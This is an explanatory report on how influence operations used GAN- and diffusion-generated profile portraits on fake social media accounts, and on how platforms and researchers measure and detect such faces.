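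The operators worked from Russia and Ukraine. They invented people who claimed to live in Kyiv, including news editors, a former aviation engineer and the author of a scientific publication on hydrography, the mapping of water. A GAN probably made these characters' faces. The operators maintained the characters and their brands on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube, Telegram and two Russian networks, Odnoklassniki and VK. They also ran several websites that posed as independent news outlets, where they claimed that the West was betraying Ukraine and that Ukraine was a failed state.

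Gleicher and Agranovich wrote that the operation apparently used profiles on many platforms to look authentic and "withstand scrutiny by platforms and researchers". A reader who doubted a columnist could search for the name and find what seemed to be the same person elsewhere. If the columnist's portrait were stolen, anyone who found the original would discredit all of those profiles at once.

The network had fewer than 4,000 followers on Facebook and fewer than 500 on Instagram. Gleicher called it "quite small", according to Axios' *Meta removed two disinformation campaigns targeting Ukraine*. Twitter banned more than a dozen related accounts, and Google removed several YouTube channels with fewer than 90 subscribers in total. In Michigan Public's *Facebook, YouTube and Twitter remove disinformation targeting Ukraine* (2022), Gleicher said that such operators were "getting caught sooner"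 and no longer reached the audiences they would have reached a few years earlier.

The follower counts support the second half of that statement. The first half is harder to check, because Gleicher and Agranovich did not say when the operators created the accounts. Facebook follower counts also do not measure how many people read the articles. Chowdhury found in *Russian Disinfo Groups Used AI-Generated Profiles To Target Ukrainians* (2022) that columns by the invented writers were still online in early March on SouthFront, a pro-Russian website.

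Meta also found links to a network that it had removed in April 2020. It had connected that network to people in Russia and the Donbas region of Ukraine, and to SouthFront and NewsFront, two media organizations in Crimea. New faces had not hidden the connection, which is what Gleicher's argument would predict. But Meta did not say whether the links led it to the new accounts or whether it found them after it had started investigating. The links also suggest that the earlier removal had not stopped the people behind that network.

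The same announcement covered a hacking campaign by Ghostwriter, a group that security researchers connect to Belarus. The group tried to break into the email and social media accounts of Ukrainian military officials, journalists and public figures to post disinformation in their names. One video it tried to spread this way supposedly showed Ukrainian soldiers surrendering. Ghostwriter targeted real people's accounts, so its campaign is not evidence about whether generated faces help fake accounts, although some news reports treated the two campaigns together.

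### Two-thirds of the networks removed in 2022

By December 2022, Meta had found that more than two-thirds of the influence operations it had removed that year had probably used GAN faces. This is a share of networks, not accounts, so it doesn't measure how much each operation relied on the technique. A network with a dozen such portraits counts as much as one with hundreds.

Nimmo, who had moved from Graphika to lead Meta's threat intelligence work, told Bond that operators seemed to regard the faces as "a better and better way to hide", because a person who does not exist cannot complain about a stolen photo. But he said that someone who has looked at 200 or 300 generated portraits starts to recognize them, so to a trained investigator the operators were "throwing up another signal" that an account was fake.

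This is the best support for the stronger claim that NBC attributed to Gleicher in 2019, that the faces made the operators more likely to get caught. But Nimmo was talking about trained people, not automated systems, and an investigator has to find an account before its photo can raise suspicion. A generated face is probably more useful for expanding an investigation than for starting one. In the PeaceData case, Graphika noticed that a Facebook friend of one invented editor also seemed to have a generated face, which was one of its reasons for thinking that the operators had acquired fake friends to make him look legitimate.

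### Why the practice spread

If generated faces do not help operators evade detection, they must be popular for other reasons. One reason is that they are easy to get. Nimmo pointed out that downloading a face is easier than stealing a photo or a whole account. People will use something that takes almost no effort even if it helps them very little, so the popularity of generated faces is weak evidence that they work.

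Generated faces also helped fake accounts evade reverse image search, though this did not help against the systems Gleicher was describing. Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020* presents the faces as a response to researchers who had long used reverse image search to catch propagandists.

How much a profile photo matters to users depends on what the account is used for. Few people would have studied the portrait of an Argentine account that had liked a minister's post. PeaceData's editors, however, had to persuade individual writers to work for them, and several agreed. The fee and the working website may have reassured these writers more than the portraits did, but if the photos had been stolen, any recruit who looked them up could have discovered that the editors were fake.

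Operators may have misjudged what exposed them. CNN reported that Facebook does not usually publish the technical indicators it uses to connect accounts, because doing so could tip off the people it is looking for. An operator whose accounts disappear cannot easily tell whether the cause was the photos, the devices or the posting schedule, and the photos are the easiest of these to change.

### From 2022 to 2026

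In 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a covert pro-American network that had lasted almost five years, according to Vice's *Facebook and Twitter Take Down a U.S. Propaganda Operation*. Some of its fake personas had composite photos built from generated faces. According to Graphika's *Portrait Mode*, such composites are harder to detect but take too much work for a large operation. The network's long life is a reason to be careful with Gleicher's remark about operators getting caught sooner, but it is not good evidence that the composites helped the network avoid detection, because the campaign began before good face generators were freely available.

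Networks continued to use simpler portraits. In February 2023 Meta announced the removal of a Cuban network that ran pages and groups and commented on other people's posts. The Buenos Aires Times reported that many of the network's accounts had photos that were probably AI-generated. By 2025 DFRLab was describing a move from GANs to diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a review of influence operations that used AI, listed profile pictures that still carried an AI watermark. The review, from the same year, found that AI-assisted operations still had little success reaching real audiences.

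Gleicher's last known public comments on networks with generated faces were about the Ukraine removal in February 2022. Bond quoted him that December in her article about the faces, but only on the departure of Meta's contacts at Twitter after Elon Musk bought the company. In his quoted remarks from 2020 to 2022, Gleicher did not return to the question of whether a generated face makes an account easier or harder to detect.

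## How much a generated face reveals about an account

The stronger claim that NBC attributed to Gleicher depends on how well people or software can recognize generated faces, and on how much more common those faces are on fake accounts than on real ones. Since 2019, outside researchers have measured both things for GAN faces, mostly on Twitter and LinkedIn.

### Why the eyes line up

The most useful clue is the position of the eyes. StyleGAN, the Nvidia program behind This Person Does Not Exist, puts them in almost the same place in every portrait because its developers aligned the faces in the real photos they trained it on. The discriminator, the part of the program trained to distinguish generated faces from real ones, could have used misplaced eyes to detect a fake, so the generator learned to copy the alignment.

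An investigator needs several portraits to see whether their features line up, and can check by laying them over one another and averaging the colors at each point. Hair, jaws and backgrounds that differ will blur, while features that coincide stay sharp. In *Photo forensics for AI-generated faces*, the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid averaged 400 StyleGAN2 faces and got a distinct face with almost perfectly focused eyes. The average of 400 real LinkedIn photos was nondescript.

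Farid and his colleagues also built an automatic test on this regularity. Their program learns to rebuild StyleGAN faces from a small number of basic images, then uses those images to rebuild the photo in question. It does this well for StyleGAN faces and badly for most real photos, especially around the eyes. The test caught more than 99 percent of the GAN faces and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the real photos, in which the person happened to be positioned like a GAN face.

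### What people notice

Ordinary viewers do little better than guess when telling generated faces from real ones. In a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Farid, 315 people looked at 128 faces one at a time, half of them real, and were right 48.2 percent of the time. Another 219 people got a short lesson on typical flaws and learned after each answer whether it was correct. Farid reports in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* that this group was right 59.0 percent of the time.

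This seems to conflict with Nimmo's remark that people can learn to spot generated portraits. But Nimmo was describing his experience rather than a controlled test, and his investigators had more information than the people in the experiment, who saw only the face. The investigators could compare portraits from several accounts and see the names, friends and posts that came with each face.

Later GAN faces were even harder to detect. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues used StyleGAN3 and found that typical viewers identified only about 30 percent of the generated faces. Super-recognizers, people with exceptional ability to recognize faces, identified 41 percent. In new groups given five minutes of training, typical viewers identified 51 percent and super-recognizers 64 percent. The researchers had left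 out faces with glasses or hats, some of the objects GANs draw worst, so a generated photo on an actual account might offer more clues.

### Two counts on Twitter

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, estimated how many active Twitter accounts had GAN faces. They took a random sample of 254,275 accounts that posted on June 1, 2023, and measured how far the eyes in each photo were from the usual GAN position:

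G = (‖L − L₀‖ + ‖R − R₀‖) / (2√2)

L and R are the positions of the two eyes, and L₀ and R₀ are their usual positions in GAN images, with the picture's width and height each set to 1. G is 0 for a perfect match and can't exceed 1. The team kept photos with G below 0.02. In a picture 400 pixels wide, the eyes would be on average within about 11 pixels of their usual GAN positions.

This left 1,181 photos, which two of the researchers inspected. They agreed that 54 (0.021 percent of the sample) were very likely GAN faces and that 113 (0.044 percent) were at least likely ones. They treat these figures as a lower bound, because the test misses heavily stretched or tilted pictures and because one researcher's doubt was enough to exclude a photo. These shares would correspond to roughly 8,500 to 17,900 accounts active on Twitter each day.

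Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 1,420 accounts with GAN faces to see what such accounts do. The largest group, 1,066 accounts, retweeted the same few sources, including Elon Musk, Donald Trump Jr. and an anime distributor. Another 246 posted replies containing forged screenshots of Musk's tweets that led to scam websites, and 67 posted text written by ChatGPT. The researchers and a Twitter user known as conspirator0 had picked out these accounts as suspicious, so the set doesn't show how accounts with generated faces are typically used.

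The set offers some support for Gleicher's view that platforms look at behavior. By December 2023 Twitter had suspended all 1,066 retweeting accounts but only 14.9 percent of the others. Both groups had GAN faces, so Twitter was evidently acting on something besides the photos.

A larger study came from Ruhr University Bochum and partner institutions. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, collected the profile photos of 14,989,385 accounts that posted between March 7 and 15, 2023. They processed the photos as follows:

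1. A quick filter discarded photos with no face or only a small one. This removed 57 percent of them.
2. A neural network scored the rest. The team had trained it on faces from This Person Does Not Exist and on real photos, after uploading both to Twitter and downloading them again so that they had the same compression as actual profile photos.
3. The researchers labeled the 1,000 highest-scoring photos from a tenth of the collection by hand. They used half of the labels they were sure of to choose a cutoff score and the other half to estimate errors.

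The system flagged 7,723 photos, or 0.052 percent. Ricker and colleagues estimate that it missed about 3 percent of the GAN faces from this source and that 1.4 percent of the flagged photos were real. The estimate leaves out 90 photos that the researchers couldn't classify, so the true error rates may be higher.

More than half of the accounts with generated faces were created in 2023, compared with 6 percent of accounts with other photos. Nine months after the data collection, Twitter had suspended 52 percent of the accounts with generated faces and 5 percent of a random sample of the others. One spam network explains part of this gap, since 1,996 of the accounts with generated faces had exactly 106 followers. But even if Twitter suspended that entire group, it also suspended about 35 percent of the remaining accounts with generated faces.

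A generated face was therefore a warning sign on Twitter in 2023, but a rare one. If the 5 percent rate holds for the whole collection, Twitter suspended about 750,000 accounts with other photos and about 4,000 with generated faces. A perfect detector of generated faces would then have flagged about one in 190 of the suspended accounts.

The spam network was also easy to recognize without a face detector. Its operators had created almost all of the accounts within five days and given them German-sounding usernames. They had also reused the portraits, although they could have generated a new one for each account for free.

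### The salespeople on LinkedIn

In December 2021, either Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory or her colleague Josh Goldstein received a sales pitch on LinkedIn from "Keenan Ramsey", who supposedly worked for the communications company RingCentral. Her portrait showed one earring, centered eyes and hair that faded into the background. The researchers found the same face on generated.photos. New York University, where Ramsey claimed to have studied, had no record of her degree.

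For *This salesperson does not exist*, Goldstein and DiResta (2022) looked through RingCentral's listed employees and found 15 portraits with matching eyes. They also followed LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" suggestions from one suspicious profile to the next. They stopped at 1,003 accounts, which together named more than 60 current employers. A commercial detector rated 968 of the 975 photos it examined as more than 90 percent likely to come from a GAN.

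These accounts were used to find customers. Some belonged to marketing firms that sold this service to other companies, and one firm advertised its "AI-generated avatars". The accounts broke LinkedIn's rules because their profiles listed false careers and degrees, but an investigator who took each generated face as a sign of a political operation would have been wrong about all of them.

The case also supports Nimmo's point that the photo can be a signal, because Ramsey's portrait made the researchers suspicious. But they saw it only because the account happened to write to someone who studied fake accounts for a living. A platform can't count on that, and would need software to check its users' photos.

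### Why most flags can be wrong

*Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (Aniano Porcile, Gindi and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that LinkedIn had used and later replaced. It caught 98 percent of faces from the generators in its training data and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of real photos. Because generated faces are so rare, even that small error rate can flag more real photos than fake ones.

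Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 0.03 percent of them, or 300, have GAN faces. A detector catches all 300 but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other accounts, or about 1,000. Fewer than one in four of the roughly 1,300 flags are correct. The table applies the published error rates to the same hypothetical platform, assuming they would carry over.

| Detector | GAN faces caught | Real photos wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
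|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 100% | 0.1% | 300 | 1,000 | 23% |
| Aniano Porcile and colleagues | 98% | 0.5% | 294 | 5,000 | 6% |
| Farid | 99% | 1% | 297 | 10,000 | 3% |
| Ricker and colleagues | 97% | about 0.0007% | 291 | 7 | 98% |

Yang and colleagues had this problem with real accounts. They judged at most 113 of the 1,181 photos that passed their eye test to be GAN faces, so about nine in ten were false alarms.

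Ricker and colleagues largely avoided false alarms by building a detector for one kind of face on one platform and setting a very high cutoff. So false alarms are avoidable, at least when operators use a face generator that the platform knows well. But even a correct flag shows only that the picture is artificial. Goldstein and DiResta note that an artist who works with AI may have a legitimate reason to use such a portrait.

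The detector's flags are more reliable when the platform first selects accounts by their behavior. Suppose the platform finds 1,000 accounts that someone registered in one batch to promote the same website, and 300 of them have generated faces. The detector from the illustration would again catch all 300 and would wrongly flag 0.1 percent of the other 700, which is less than one account, so nearly every flag would be right. The behavior would already have cast doubt on the accounts, and the faces would strengthen the case, which is a more modest role than the stronger claim suggests.

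### Cropped and composite faces

Operators could weaken the eye clue just by zooming in slightly before uploading a picture, which moved the eyes. Ricker and colleagues found 303 photos in their collection that were almost certainly generated but that the eye test of Yang and colleagues would have missed. A detector can learn to allow for this if its developers train it on cropped and rotated examples, as Farid recommends.

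In the pro-American network that Graphika and Stanford described in 2022, one persona posed as someone in the Middle East. For its picture, the operators pasted a face onto a businessman's body and put both in front of a university building in Baghdad. The face was untraceable, but a reverse image search found the body on a 2012 fashion blog and the background on the university's website.

The face took longer to check because Graphika had to crop the picture to center the face and then lay four other GAN faces over it. The eyes then lined up almost exactly. The analysts wrote that such editing slowed them down and left them less confident in their conclusions.

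### Portraits from diffusion models

Diffusion models removed the clue because they are not tied to one set of aligned portraits. The eyes can be anywhere in the image, so Farid's alignment test fails. LinkedIn's detector, which was trained on faces from several generators, did better on some unfamiliar ones but caught only 19.4 percent of faces from Midjourney, a diffusion-based tool. The Twitter counts from 2023 leave out diffusion portraits, so they no longer show how common generated profile photos are.

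DFRLab found in 2025 that the new tools had also fixed many of the older flaws. A user can ask for symmetrical glasses or none, and for a believable building in the background. The remaining errors tended to be in hands, lettering and patterned fabric, and the generators were already improving at hands and lettering. Some operators made their portraits easier to identify as generated. Three fake Facebook accounts that promoted a pro-Russian party in Moldova used portraits with the watermark of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, still in the corner.

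Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, showed 450 diffusion images and 149 real photos to 50,444 people. Participants' accuracy in telling them apart varied with the complexity of the scene, the kind of flaw, the viewing time and whether a person had selected the images. An operator who needs one portrait can also select, by generating twenty and keeping the most convincing.

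Training people to judge a face as a whole, rather than look for errors, may help them spot AI-generated faces. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* reported in August 2026 on an Australian National University study that tried this. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Participants who learned these differences almost doubled their accuracy. But plenty of real people are symmetrical and attractive, so the method is a poor basis for removing a single account.

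Platforms shrink and compress every picture, which can make generated faces harder for automatic detectors to identify. One detector that Ricker and colleagues tested separated GAN faces from real ones perfectly before Twitter processed the images. Afterward, it ranked a generated face above a real one only about 92 percent of the time. *TrueFake* (2025) presents a collection of 600,000 images for studying this problem. To build it, researchers shared 180,000 images on Facebook, X and Telegram.

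Newer methods test how an image responds to a diffusion model instead of looking for particular flaws. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Diffusion Snap-Back Reconstruction* (2025) describes a method that adds noise to a picture, has the model remove it, and compares the result with the original. As the noise increases, generated images tend to change smoothly, while real photos often change more abruptly. The method doesn't depend on the position of the eyes. But *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, published in April 2026, still describes current tools as too inaccurate to separate real from generated content.

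As with GAN faces, comparing accounts works better than studying one portrait. Before the COP28 climate summit in 2023, a network on X promoted the summit's president using accounts with similarly composed portraits of women in front of landmarks in the United Arab Emirates. DFRLab produced similar series by giving image generators the same prompt and changing only the nationality. In a network linked to the Israeli marketing firm STOIC, the same invented men appeared on several accounts with slight variations. Midjourney makes four pictures at a time, so DFRLab suggested that three lookalikes could point to a fourth account not yet found.

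A careful operator could avoid this by writing a different prompt for every portrait, but many don't. In *Cheap Tricks*, Graphika reported that the pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage had continued to use GAN faces, so the old eye test could still identify some of its accounts. Spamouflage also gave one X account the same AI-generated face as the narrator of a video it was spreading. Other accounts in the review were recognizable from their posts. X accounts that Graphika connected to a campaign called Sneer Review repeated themselves every week, sometimes with identical comments, which better portraits would not have hidden.
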